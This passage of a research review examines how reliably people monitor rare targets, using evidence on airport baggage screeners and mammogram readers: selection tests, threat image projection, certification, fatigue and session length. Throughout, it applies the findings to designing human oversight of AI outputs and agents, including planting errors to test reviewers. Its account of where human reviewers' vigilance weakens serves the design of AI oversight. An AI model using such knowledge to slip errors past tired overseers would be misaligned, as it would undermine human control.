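Unlike pilot selection, airport baggage screening produces a running record of how well each employee monitors. Screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide within seconds whether each bag may pass. Almost no bags contain a weapon, so many airports test screeners by inserting images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real bags and counting how many each screener catches. Researchers can therefore compare scores on a hiring test with months of detection at work. The job is also closer than flying to that of an overseer who reviews an AI system's outputs one after another, most of which are sound.

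### Testing applicants

Lofaro, Gibb and colleagues (1994), in *A Protocol for Selecting Airline Passenger Baggage Screeners*, analysed the job for the FAA to determine what a hiring test should measure. Three of the researchers trained and qualified as screeners, and the team observed 96 people at work. The best screeners considered the size, shape and density of objects, the clutter around them, and whether separate items could together make a bomb. The weakest asked for a search only when something was opaque or looked like one of the FAA's standard test items, which was enough to pass the official checks but not to find a real threat. Lofaro and colleagues concluded that the job needs vigilance as well as several perceptual abilities.

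The tests that airports later adopted mainly measure perceptual ability. According to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, many European airports test applicants' visual abilities, for example with the X-Ray Object Recognition Test (ORT). As Schwaninger, Hardmeier and Hofer (2005) describe it in *Aviation Security Screeners*, the test uses eight guns and eight knives. Applicants see each weapon for ten seconds beforehand, so that nobody fails for not knowing what the weapons look like. A weapon is harder to find when it is at an unusual angle, when other objects lie over it, and when the bag is cluttered, and the test has an easy and a hard level of each factor. Combining these levels for all sixteen weapons gives 128 images, and each bag also appears once without its weapon, for a total of 256. Applicants see each image for four seconds, about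 as long as a screener has at a busy checkpoint, and judge whether the bag is safe.

Schwaninger and colleagues gave the ORT to 134 working screeners and 134 novices. Angle, overlap and clutter all made detection much worse in both groups, and the screeners did only moderately better than the novices. The screeners did far better than the novices on the Prohibited Items Test. That test shows many kinds of forbidden object, all in an easy view and for up to ten seconds, so it mainly measures whether people know what the objects look like in an X-ray. The researchers infer that training can teach people what a bomb looks like but does much less to improve their ability to see through clutter and overlap. If so, it makes sense to hire for that ability and teach the rest. However, the novices were all men in their twenties, while the screeners averaged 41 and half were women. If younger people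 do better on such tests, the comparison understates how much experience helps.

### Screeners hired with and without the test

In 2006 Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger compared 101 screeners hired partly for passing the ORT with 453 who had never needed to pass it. To be hired, both groups had to pass a colour-blindness test, an English test and an interview.

| | Hired with the ORT | Hired without it |
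|---|---|---|
| Number of screeners | 101 | 453 |
| Average age | 35 | 49 |
| Women | 30% | 69% |
| Experience | About 1 year | 2 to 26 years, average 9.7 |

Both groups took the Prohibited Items Test, and the screeners hired with the ORT did much better. The published test statistic implies a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, with group membership accounting for 28 percent of the variation in scores. After Hardmeier and colleagues adjusted for age and experience, group membership accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation those two factors left unexplained. The remaining difference was still very unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the original gap was evidently associated with age and experience.

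Even the adjusted figure is doubtful. Everyone hired with the ORT had about a year of experience and everyone else had at least two, so the adjustment relies on an estimate of how the more experienced group would have scored after one year. The researchers did not adjust for sex, although the ratio of men to women differed greatly between the groups. The two groups also joined in different years, perhaps from different pools of applicants and with different training. To settle the matter, researchers would need to test all applicants, hire for a while without looking at the scores, and then compare the scores with later performance.

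The outcome was also performance on another computer test rather than on the job. Hardmeier and colleagues got better evidence by comparing the ORT scores of 86 screeners with 17 months of their results on images inserted at work. The correlation was .41, higher than the .34 average for work samples in pilot selection, and it was with performance on the job rather than in training. With 86 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .22 to .57.

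The researchers have an interest in these tests. The Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications offers tests for screeners, and Schwaninger and Hardmeier signed one of its newsletters as chairman and director (CASRA, 2023). Schwaninger also co-authored most of the field studies discussed below.

*Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018) reports a similar result with a shorter test. The team tested officers of the US Transportation Security Administration on XRAY Screener, which it had adapted from a mobile game. The officers searched 72 simulated bags on a tablet and tapped on anything prohibited. Those who did better were also more accurate and faster at the checkpoint. Some of this link may come from job experience, which would improve both scores, and applicants do not have that experience.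 A test adapted from a publicly available game is also easy to practise, as the US Navy found with its own battery.

Even a questionnaire has shown some promise. Rusconi, McCrory and Viding (2012), in *Self-Rated Attention to Detail Predicts Threat Detection Performance in Security X-Ray Images*, asked 124 people with no screening experience how much attention they pay to detail. They then gave an X-ray task to 15 of the high scorers and 14 of the low scorers. The high scorers had better sensitivity (d′). Comparing the two ends of the scale makes a link look stronger than it is across all applicants, most of whom score in the middle. Applicants could also easily fake their answers, as with other questionnaires.

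### Whether the tests measure vigilance

The ORT contains about 17 minutes of images, and applicants may rest after every 64 images, or about every four minutes. Half of the bags contain a weapon. Applicants never have to stay alert through a long stretch without one, so someone whose attention fades after half an hour of safe bags could still get an excellent score. XRAY Screener is even shorter, with 72 images. In the Prohibited Items Test, Schwaninger and colleagues allowed ten seconds per image so that a miss would reflect missing knowledge rather than inattention.

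These tests therefore measure visual skill and knowledge. They show whether a person can find a weapon when looking for one, which the job requires, but not whether the person will still be looking properly after hundreds of harmless bags. A hiring test for AI overseers in which half the answers contained errors would have the same limitation.

Tests of visual skill can also become outdated when the equipment changes. *Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search*, by Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues, describes a worldwide change from flat X-ray images to three-dimensional scans, which screeners can rotate and enlarge. Screeners who can rotate the image may depend less on recognising a gun from an awkward angle, so a correlation found with the older machines may not hold for the new ones.

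### Threats inserted into real bags

Many airports continuously test working screeners with threat image projection (TIP). As Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), the system randomly selects between 1 and 4 percent of passengers' bags. It then takes an X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item from a library and projects it at a random position onto the X-ray image of the bag. The screener sees what looks like an ordinary bag with a weapon in it.

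A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted an item. If it had, the item disappears and the screener examines the real bag again. Otherwise, colleagues search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. The system also alerts screeners when they miss an inserted item. It records every hit and miss, and a screener's score is the percentage of inserted items caught. EU rules require extra training for anyone who scores below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

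TIP is meant to improve performance as well as measure it. People are more likely to miss rare targets, and the inserted items make threats appear more often. The immediate feedback may also help screeners stay motivated, much as it kept up students' accuracy in the nine-minute feedback experiment.

However, the score ignores false alarms, so a screener can raise it by rejecting more bags. The airport could not supply a usable false-alarm rate because screeners also reject many bags for good reasons, such as an oversized bottle. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners at one airport found about a third of the inserted images unrealistic. A screener who has learned to spot crudely pasted images might score well without being good at finding real weapons.

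Some airports use prepared images of entire bags instead. Staff can remove unrealistic images in advance, and they can also include bags known to be harmless to measure the false-alarm rate. An employer who wants to plant errors in an AI system's output could do the same by preparing both sound and faulty answers in advance.

### How many inserted threats make a fair score

A screener's hit rate on only ten inserted items may reflect luck or how hard those items were to spot. Buser and colleagues estimated how many items are needed for a reliable hit rate. They used four years of data from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and 1,199,838 inserted items. For each half-year, they ordered each screener's items by time, paired neighbouring items and randomly split each pair between two halves of the data. They then correlated the screeners' hit rates in the two halves and averaged the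 correlation over 10,000 random splits.

In the first five half-years, about 100 items gave a reliability of roughly .7. The results closely followed the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability rises as a test gets longer:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the present reliability and k is the number of times longer the new test is. Real differences between people accumulate as the test gets longer, while luck partly cancels out. Turning the formula round gives the length needed for a chosen reliability:

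k = target × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − target))

To raise reliability from .7 to .9, the airport would have to multiply the number of items by k = (.9 × .3) / (.7 × .1), or 3.86, so it would need about 386 items instead of 100. The system inserted an item into 2.9 percent of bags. The last column below assumes that a screener looks at six bags a minute.

| Reliability | Inserted items | Bags | Hours of looking at images |
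|---|---|---|---|
| .7 | 100 | 3,450 | 10 |
| .8 | 171 | 5,900 | 16 |
| .9 | 386 | 13,300 | 37 |

Buser and colleagues regard a reliability of .7 as enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least .8 and ideally more than .9. Screeners at this airport saw an average of 345 inserted items per half-year, so it took months to score most of them fairly.

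Measuring screeners reliably also took more items as time went on. A reliability of .7 required 93 items in the first half-year and 189 in the last. A reliability of .9 would then have required 728, more than any screener saw. The average hit rate had risen above 90 percent, and with nearly everyone close to the maximum, screeners' scores differed less. The screeners may have become better at the job or just familiar with the images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year. The data don't show which, but familiarity is a serious possibility, because FAA researchers had seen screeners learn the official test items in 1994. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images whenever the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

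For certification, the precision of each person's own score matters too. If a screener catches 80 of 100 inserted items, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 71 to 87 percent. An airport with a pass mark of 75 percent could not be confident that this screener's true rate is above it.

The reliability figures have one advantage over those for most laboratory tests, because they come from many shifts, on both good and bad days. But both halves of the data cover the same days, so the figures show only that screeners differed consistently within a half-year. Buser and colleagues did not report whether the best screeners in one half-year were still the best in the next, which an employer would want to know before treating the score as a measure of a lasting trait.

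### Covert tests with real weapons

The score is useful only if people who catch inserted images also catch real weapons. To check this, Buser and colleagues used covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with prohibited items hidden in their bags. The researchers collected 1,194 results from 474 screeners and analysed 1,184 from 468, but the abstract reports 1,184 tests and 474 screeners.

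Screeners who caught more inserted images did better in the covert tests. For each standard deviation increase in TIP score, the odds of finding the item were 1.46 times as high, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 1.72. (The paper's text gives 1.48, but the model's coefficient works out to 1.46.) Screeners found the item in 79 percent of covert tests overall. Applied to that average, the odds ratio implies a detection rate of about 72 percent for screeners one standard deviation below the mean TIP score and about 85 percent for those one standard deviation above it.

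That difference is useful and is good evidence that TIP measures something real. An earlier comparison by Mitroff and colleagues was less clear, finding a correlation of .31 in one dataset and none in another. However, calling the new result a "prediction" slightly overstates it, because each screener's TIP score included items from the six months after the covert test as well as the six months before.

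The difficulty of the covert test affected detection more than the screener's TIP score did. In the model's baseline case, a screener with an average score had an 82 percent chance of finding a gun in the easiest class of test and a 35 percent chance in the hardest. Hindsight may have exaggerated this gap, because staff reviewed the difficulty ratings after they knew the results. Even so, a high TIP score does not guarantee that a screener will find a well-hidden weapon. Hit rates were also lower in the covert tests than on TIP, so a screener who catches 90 percent of inserted images should not be expected to catch 90 percent of real threats.

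Covert tests are more realistic than TIP but too rare to grade individuals, so airports need both. The screeners in this analysis averaged two or three covert tests each over four years. Covert tests also remind screeners that some threats are real objects. Otherwise, a screener who presses the button and learns that the system inserted nothing may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

### What European certification requires

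Screeners in the European Union must pass a certification process before they work alone, and must repeat it regularly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), whose requirements have applied since January 2026, defines certification as confirmation that a person has completed the training and can do the job "to an acceptable level".

Initial certification has three parts: a theory test or panel interview, a practical test, and, for people who operate X-ray equipment, a standardised image interpretation test. The images must vary in difficulty and cover every relevant category of prohibited article. For recertification, screeners repeat the theory and image tests. The national authority can then either require another practical test or evaluate their performance at work. TIP scores would be an obvious source for that evaluation. Screeners who do not pass within a reasonable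 time, normally three months at most, lose their authorisation. They must also complete training and testing in every six-month period.

The authority has to run the certification itself or appoint an independent body. An outside institute must not have ties to companies that employ screeners or to the instructors who train them, because an employer short of staff has a reason to pass people. However, an authority can let a certified instructor conduct the practical test under supervision. Test publishers supply some of the material. For example, CASRA's *X-Ray Competency assessment tests for X-ray screeners* advertises an image test that authorities can use for official certification.

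None of these parts tests sustained attention. Certified screeners have shown that they can recognise threats in images, but not that they can keep looking for them through a dull shift. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) deals with that through scheduling. Screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stop for at least ten. During that time, they can rest or do another job at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand.

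### Twenty minutes or longer

The 20-minute limit makes staffing harder, and its scientific basis is thin. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the limit probably came from laboratory research on vigilance rather than from studies of baggage screening.

In a simulation, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had screeners look at bags for an hour, either without a break or with ten minutes' rest after every 20 minutes. Detection did not get worse in either group, though those who worked without breaks reported more distress. However, one bag in eight contained a threat, which made the task much less monotonous than real screening.

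The 2023 study took place at an airport over four months. The researchers randomly assigned screeners either to continue with sessions of about 20 minutes or to work for up to an hour, with permission to stop earlier if they felt tired. They analysed only the screeners who completed at least eight sessions, 22 in the long-session group and 19 in the short-session group. The long sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, and both groups caught about 86 percent of inserted items.

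In the long sessions, the hit rate fell over time when the flow of bags was heavy, as it was for about 15 percent of images, but did not fall significantly when the number of bags per minute was low or average. An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern. When screeners looked at more than 5.4 bags a minute, their hit rate fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30, while at a slower pace it stayed level.

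Screeners also worked faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. Buser and colleagues think the screeners were saving effort. Without false-alarm rates, it is impossible to tell whether their sensitivity had dropped or their criterion for flagging a bag had become stricter.

On average, screeners in the study considered half an hour the ideal session length and said it became hard to continue after about 39 minutes. The researchers suggest that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, and CASRA's newsletter adds the condition that screeners must be able to stop when their concentration fades. When tired screeners can leave, those who still feel fresh screen the later images, so the results probably understate how much performance would decline if everyone had to continue. The groups were also small, and hit rates varied so much between screeners that the study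 could have missed a true difference of about four percentage points. The screeners worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. There is a reasonable case for somewhat longer sessions in such conditions, but the evidence does not support a fixed hour.

### How much depends on the screener

The largest of these field studies also gives the best available estimate of how much of the variation in detection at work comes from differences between screeners. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed 642,035 inserted items seen by 1,482 screeners over two years at a European airport. The screeners worked partly at the noisy checkpoint and partly in a quiet remote room. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much the hit rate varied between screeners and between sessions for the same screener.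 Converted to hit rates, the results are as follows.

| Source of difference | Effect on an average hit rate of 87% |
|---|---|
| Screener, one standard deviation below or above average | 80% or 92% |
| Session of the same screener, one standard deviation below or above average | 83% or 90% |
| Quiet room instead of the checkpoint | Rises by about 1 point |
| From the start to the end of a 20-minute session | Falls by about 1 point |

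Excluding chance variation from individual images, differences between screeners accounted for more than three quarters of the remaining variance, and differences between sessions accounted for the rest. The split was almost the same in the four-month study. This suggests that stable differences between people matter more in this job than their state on the day. The session figure is uncertain because screeners saw only about two inserted items per session, and it also includes changes in the kinds of bags screened.

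The difference between screeners cannot be attributed to a trait of vigilance alone, because it also reflects visual skill, training, experience and readiness to reject bags, and the data cannot separate these factors. The small decline during a session does not rule out differences in vigilance, since a screener who is inattentive from the start would have a low hit rate throughout.

Latscha and colleagues conclude that better selection and training are more promising than moving screeners to a quiet room. A rough calculation modestly supports this for selection. If an airport hired the top-scoring half of applicants on a test that correlated .41 with performance, and applicants differed as much as these screeners did, the average hit rate would rise from about 87 to 89 percent, compared with 88 percent for the quiet room. The true gain could be larger, because applicants probably differ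 more than people who have already passed selection.

Choosing screeners by their results at work would do more. If the airport waited until each screener's TIP score had a reliability of .9 and then gave the X-ray position only to the better half, their average would be about 91 percent, though some of the gain might come from screeners who reject more harmless bags. The airport would not have to dismiss the others, because checkpoints also need people to search bags and help passengers. In 1994, Lofaro and colleagues found that Newark airport did something similar by assigning its most capable screeners to the most difficult concourses.

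## How radiologists differ and what their tests predict

Reading mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, resembles baggage screening. The reader looks at one image after another, fewer than one in a hundred of which shows a cancer, and either clears each woman or recalls her for further tests. Mammogram readers have far more training than baggage screeners, though, and hospitals later learn about many of the cancers that readers missed. This makes them a good group for studying how much qualified people differ and whether a test can identify the weaker ones.

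### How much qualified readers differ

*Range of Radiologist Performance in a Population-based Screening Cohort* (Salim, Dembrower and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1.19 million mammograms from Stockholm. Among the 24 radiologists who read more than 5,000 a year, the best quarter caught 84 percent of cancers on average and the worst quarter 63 percent. Chance explains only part of this 21-point gap. A trade news report, AuntMinnie's *Radiologists reading mammograms show wide variation*, gives a total of 4,723 cancers, or about 160 for each of the 24 radiologists. With that many cancers each, equally good radiologists would have shown a gap of about 9 points by chance.

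Some of the gap could still come from a difference in criterion, because a reader who recalls more women will catch more cancers. False-alarm rates ranged from about 2 percent in the best quarter to 5 percent in the worst, but it is unclear whether the same radiologists were best on both measures. If they were, d′ would be 3.0 for the best quarter and 2.0 for the worst. If the readers who caught the most cancers also raised the most false alarms, d′ would be 2.6 for them and 2.4 for those who caught the fewest. The radiologists differed in skill either way, but it is hard to say by how much.

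The Stockholm radiologists also read different women's mammograms, whereas in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200. They caught between 63 and 97 percent of the cancers and wrongly flagged between 15 and 66 percent of the healthy women. Because the set contained only 30 cancers, luck could explain much of the variation in how many they caught, but not the variation in false alarms. Radiologists who read mammograms routinely caught about as many cancers as those who did not (85 and 84 percent), but they flagged fewer healthy women (34 percent, compared with 44 percent), so a score that counted only cancers caught would have missed the benefit of their experience.

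False alarms also account for most disagreements in real screening. In England two people read every mammogram. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) examined 401,682 cases in which neither reader knew the other's verdict. The readers agreed on 97.2 percent of women who had been screened before, but two readers who each recalled about 4 percent of women at random would agree on 92.8 percent.

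The cases that at least one reader wanted to recall are more informative. The other reader disagreed in 18 percent of these cases when the woman had cancer or developed it by her next screening, and in 62 percent when she did not. Agreement was lowest between two readers with high recall rates, because they recalled different additional women. A lower criterion alone would not produce this pattern, since both readers should mostly add the same borderline cases.

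### The same reader twice

Radiologists also change their verdicts when they reread the same scan. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists each read 65 lung scans twice and changed their verdicts on 11 to 21 of them. About half of the 65 scans looked abnormal, so readers would change their minds much less often in screening, where most images are plainly normal.

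Two studies of breast ultrasound measured readers' self-agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon*, two readers had kappas of .64 and .83 for their final verdicts. In *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, kappa for describing a lump fell from .77 when the readings were a month apart to .56 when they were three months apart. Readers may have remembered some cases after a month, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Quinn and colleagues warn against using kappa when targets are rare. In their data, kappa was much lower for women without cancer than for women with it, even though readers disagreed far less often about the women without cancer.

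A reader who catches 80 percent of the cancers in a set of mammograms on two occasions may catch partly different ones each time. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, showed 39 readers 160 mammograms for half a second each and repeated this at least a month later. Only 13 of the readers rated individual images consistently enough to reach an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of .6. Readers normally take much longer than half a second, so this result probably exaggerates their inconsistency.

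*Errors in visual search* describes how to tell momentary slips from lasting blind spots by showing people the same images twice and counting the targets they miss both times. A reader who misses 10 percent of targets on each pass will miss only 1 percent twice (10 percent of 10 percent) if the misses are random slips, 10 percent if they are always the same targets, and something in between if they are a mixture. An employer could run the same test with errors planted in an AI system's output. A second look would catch many random slips, but someone with a blind spot would need training or a colleague who does not share it.

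Some perceptual errors may be particular to the individual radiologist. In *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* (Wang, Manassi and colleagues, 2022), 13 radiologists briefly saw simulated tumours and then reproduced their shapes. The researchers split each radiologist's errors into two random halves. The halves correlated .37, compared with .22 between different radiologists, so each radiologist misjudged shapes partly in their own way, at least within one session.

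Radiologists' error rates also vary with the time of day. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* reports that the error rate of 32 radiologists in specialist training rose from 1.1 percent in the morning to 3.7 percent after midnight, though night-time patients may also have been harder to diagnose.

### The PERFORMS test

Britain's National Health Service requires its mammogram readers to take a test called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). The organisers work with a panel of ten experienced radiologists to choose 60 difficult cases for each set, about a third of them cancers. A normal case qualifies only if the woman's next mammogram, three years later, was also normal. Readers view the images at their own hospital, learn the right answers at the end of the set, and later see how they compare with their colleagues.

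The organisers flag readers who score far below the others. The cutoff is the 25th percentile minus one and a half times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues applied this rule to 110 readers from six countries who took a shorter version of the test. The readers caught 74 percent of the cancers on average, but individual scores ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Because scores varied so widely, the cutoff was only 19.4 percent, and three readers fell below it. A reader who missed three quarters of the cancers would not have been flagged. The cutoff depends on how the other readers score, so scoring above it does not show that someone meets any fixed standard.

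*The relationship between mammography readers real-life performance and performance in a test-set* compares the PERFORMS test scores of 452 English readers with three years of their screening results. Every reader had completed at least five test sets and read at least 4,500 mammograms as the first of two readers. The correlation between test and real-life performance was .179 for the cancer detection rate, .146 for the recall rate, and .263 for positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer.

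The paper calls these correlations strong, but the largest accounts for only 7 percent of the variation. With a correlation of .179, about 56 percent of readers in the better half on the test would also be in the better half at work. The test may predict recall rates at work least well because a needless recall in the test does not frighten or inconvenience anyone.

Readers' real-life detection rates are imprecise, which makes the test look less predictive than it is. A reader who saw 4,500 women, the minimum, would be expected to find about 35 cancers but could easily find 24 or 46 by chance. If every reader had seen only the minimum, chance would account for about 70 percent of the variation in detection rates, and the correlation between the test and readers' true rates would be about .34. Many readers saw more women, so the correlation is probably lower. However, all these readers had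 already qualified and kept in practice, and this restricted range may have reduced the correlation.

### A weaker group and an uncertain individual

Of the 452 readers, 56 had been flagged on at least one PERFORMS set during the three years.

| Results in real screening | Flagged on PERFORMS | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 56 | 396 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Standard deviation of that rate | 1.5 | 1.5 |
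| Women recalled | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14% | 17% |

The low scorers recalled about as many women as the others but found fewer cancers. If they had only been applying a stricter criterion, they would have recalled fewer women too, so they appear to be less skilled. English readers must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At that volume, a gap of 0.7 cancers per 1,000 mammograms amounts to three or four cancers a year, although the other reader may catch them.

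Yet the gap between the groups is only about half as large as the standard deviation within each. If detection rates follow a bell curve, about a third of the flagged readers found more cancers than the average unflagged reader. A randomly chosen flagged reader would have a lower detection rate than a randomly chosen unflagged reader about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Luck largely averages out over 56 people, but a single bad set was enough to flag a reader, so any one reader may have been flagged because of bad luck.

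Extra training for everyone flagged is therefore sensible, because it will help the group on average and do little harm to those who don't need it. But dismissing them all would remove many competent readers. Michalopoulou and colleagues likewise treat a low score as a reason to investigate.

Judging radiologists by their record at work instead of a test is slow. In *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014) calculated that it takes 2,770 mammograms to be confident that a radiologist with a typical American detection rate is not among the worst tenth. That is more than the average American radiologist reads in a year. For recall rates, 120 were enough, because recalls are much more common than cancers. When the researchers followed four radiologists for three years, two fell below the threshold in one year, but all four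 were clearly above it when the years were combined.

A single PERFORMS set, by contrast, contains about as many cancers as readers find in 2,700 screened women. Burnside and colleagues suggest using real results to identify possible underperformers, then testing them on a set with many cancers. An employer of AI overseers could do the same if real errors are rare. But like the hiring tests for baggage screeners, a test full of errors would not show who stays alert when errors are rare.

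### Aptitude before training

PERFORMS assesses people who have already trained. An employer hiring beginners would rather know which of them will become good at the job. Sunday, Donnelly and Gauthier designed the Vanderbilt Chest Radiograph Test with this question in mind (*Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging*, 2017). In each of its 78 scored trials, a person sees two chest X-rays side by side and guesses which of the four lungs contains a cancerous nodule. The correct answer then appears for two seconds. Beginners receive almost no other instruction, so the score reflects how well they learn from examples.

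The 108 online volunteers averaged 53 percent correct, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing, and a group of five radiologists and trainee radiologists averaged 82 percent. The volunteers' scores had a reliability of .80 within the one sitting, but the researchers did not retest anyone. The scores correlated .23 with memory for unfamiliar computer-generated objects and only .12 with memory for faces, so the test seems to measure something fairly specific.

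None of this shows that beginners who score well become better radiologists, because the radiologists' high scores could come entirely from training. Sunday and colleagues describe predicting the results of training as a long-term goal, which would require testing people before they train and following them for years.

Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, found no test of visual or spatial ability that could identify future experts. In one study they describe, medical students who were better at finding hidden figures in a picture were also better at finding lung nodules, but this was not true of radiologists, perhaps because training had come to matter more than aptitude. In another, trainees who were better at building Lego models from a diagram got better ratings for reading X-rays, but nobody had followed this up. Radiologists were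 no better than other people at finding the character in the *Where's Waldo?* books, so their skill at searching X-rays does not seem to be a general talent for searching.

### Two hundred mammograms in a row

The tests above provide little evidence on whether readers get worse during a session. In the largest study of that question, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues followed 360 readers in England as they examined the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. They counted how many cases each reader had examined since a break of at least 20 minutes, up to a maximum of 200. A typical case took 36 seconds, so 200 cases took most readers about two hours. They also counted cancers found within three years of screening, which let them identify many that both of a woman's readers had missed.

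| Cases since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 74 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 61 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55 seconds |

Readers recalled fewer women and worked faster, while the cancer detection rate did not change significantly. In a programme that screens two million women a year, lowering the recall rate from 4.66 to 3.24 percent would spare about 28,400 women unnecessary tests. Readers' sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, and their criterion for recalling women became stricter.

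These are observations of ordinary work, so the researchers looked for other explanations.

- The women at the start of a session might have differed from those at the end. The data came from a trial in which, for half of the sessions, the two readers went through the same women in opposite orders. Recalls and reading times fell for both readers, which rules this out.
- Readers who choose long sessions might be faster and recall fewer women throughout. The researchers repeated the analysis using only sessions above a given length, so that early and late cases came from the same sessions, and found the same pattern at every length.
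- Readers might have moved difficult cases to another point in the session. The software recorded such changes. The main analysis left those cases out, and including them did not alter the conclusions.
- The definition of a break might have mattered. Using 10 minutes, or one, three or eight hours, gave similar results.

These checks make the fall in recalls convincing, but the evidence that detection held steady is weaker than the headline suggests. The researchers estimate that the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases, with a plausible range of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 8 percent, with a range from a 21 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. The study therefore rules out a collapse in detection but not a modest decline.

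### Norway and the laboratory

In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway and found a modest decline. The first two columns of figures below come from their model, and d′ and the criterion c are calculated using the formulas of signal detection theory.

| Position since a 15-minute break | Cancers caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
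|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

The radiologists missed more cancers as a session went on, but d′ barely changed. Their criterion became stricter, as in England. The two studies' conclusions about detection differ, but their estimates are compatible. In Norway, the number of cancers found per reading fell by about a tenth between positions 10 and 200, well within the English range.

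The Norwegian figures are also less certain. Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist caught it, so their count leaves out cancers that both overlooked. Some staff also appear to have told radiologists about suspicious cases, which the radiologists then read first. The researchers therefore excluded the first three positions in each session. But if obvious cancers were still more common early on, later cancers would have been harder to find, and detection would seem to fall even if radiologists read equally well throughout.

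The studies differ more in their practical advice than in their results. Backmann and colleagues suggest that sessions of about 60 to 70 mammograms may be best, while Taylor-Phillips and colleagues would let readers continue to 200 if they wish. Even in the Norwegian figures, detection is about 4 percentage points lower in a long session, compared with a difference of 21 points between the best and worst quarters of busy radiologists in Stockholm.

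Laboratory studies have found larger declines. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (2014), Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues reanalysed six experiments in which experienced readers and trainees examined sets with many abnormal cases. The share of abnormalities they caught fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 lung scans. Over 60 bone X-rays, the share caught stayed level and false alarms fell. Detection improved in sets of 27 mammograms and did not decline significantly in sets of 50.

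None of these experiments was designed to study time on task, and most used only a few different case orders, so some late cases may simply have been harder. The readers also knew that no patient's health depended on their answers. The fall of 41 points stands out because the scans in that experiment scrolled past at a fixed speed, so a reader whose attention wandered could not slow down.

### Why self-paced reading may be different

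A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, so a reader whose mind wanders for ten seconds takes ten seconds longer but can still find a cancer. In Mackworth's experiments, the pointer's double jump was over in a moment, and observers who missed it could not look again. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important difference between breast screening and the classic experiments, along with the readers' desire to help patients. English readers could also largely choose when to take a break.

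Other findings fit this explanation, including those from the fixed-speed lung scans and from the baggage screeners whose detection fell only when bags came quickly. But no one has randomly assigned expert readers to set their own pace or follow a machine's, so the effect of pacing is still inferred from comparisons between quite different tasks. Mammogram readers are also unusually practised. And the English readers could stop when they were tired, so their results do not show what would happen if a manager made them read 200 cases without a break.

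Some overseers of AI work under similar conditions. Someone who checks a queue of finished reports, answers or code changes can reread a doubtful passage and leave the rest until later, so limiting sessions to 20 or 30 minutes may not help them much. Someone who watches an AI agent act in real time, or has a few seconds to stop a vehicle, is closer to Mackworth's observers. A daily quota can make checking a queue more like real-time monitoring, because a reviewer who has fallen behind can't slow down.

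Even reviewers who set their own pace may become more reluctant to object as a session goes on. The harm this does depends on how readily they objected at the start. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues suggest that mammogram readers in England recall women so readily at first that nearly all the recalls they later drop are false alarms. A reviewer of AI output who objects only to blatant errors raises few false alarms, so becoming more reluctant would mostly let more real errors through.

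## Attention tests required of train drivers and automated-car test drivers

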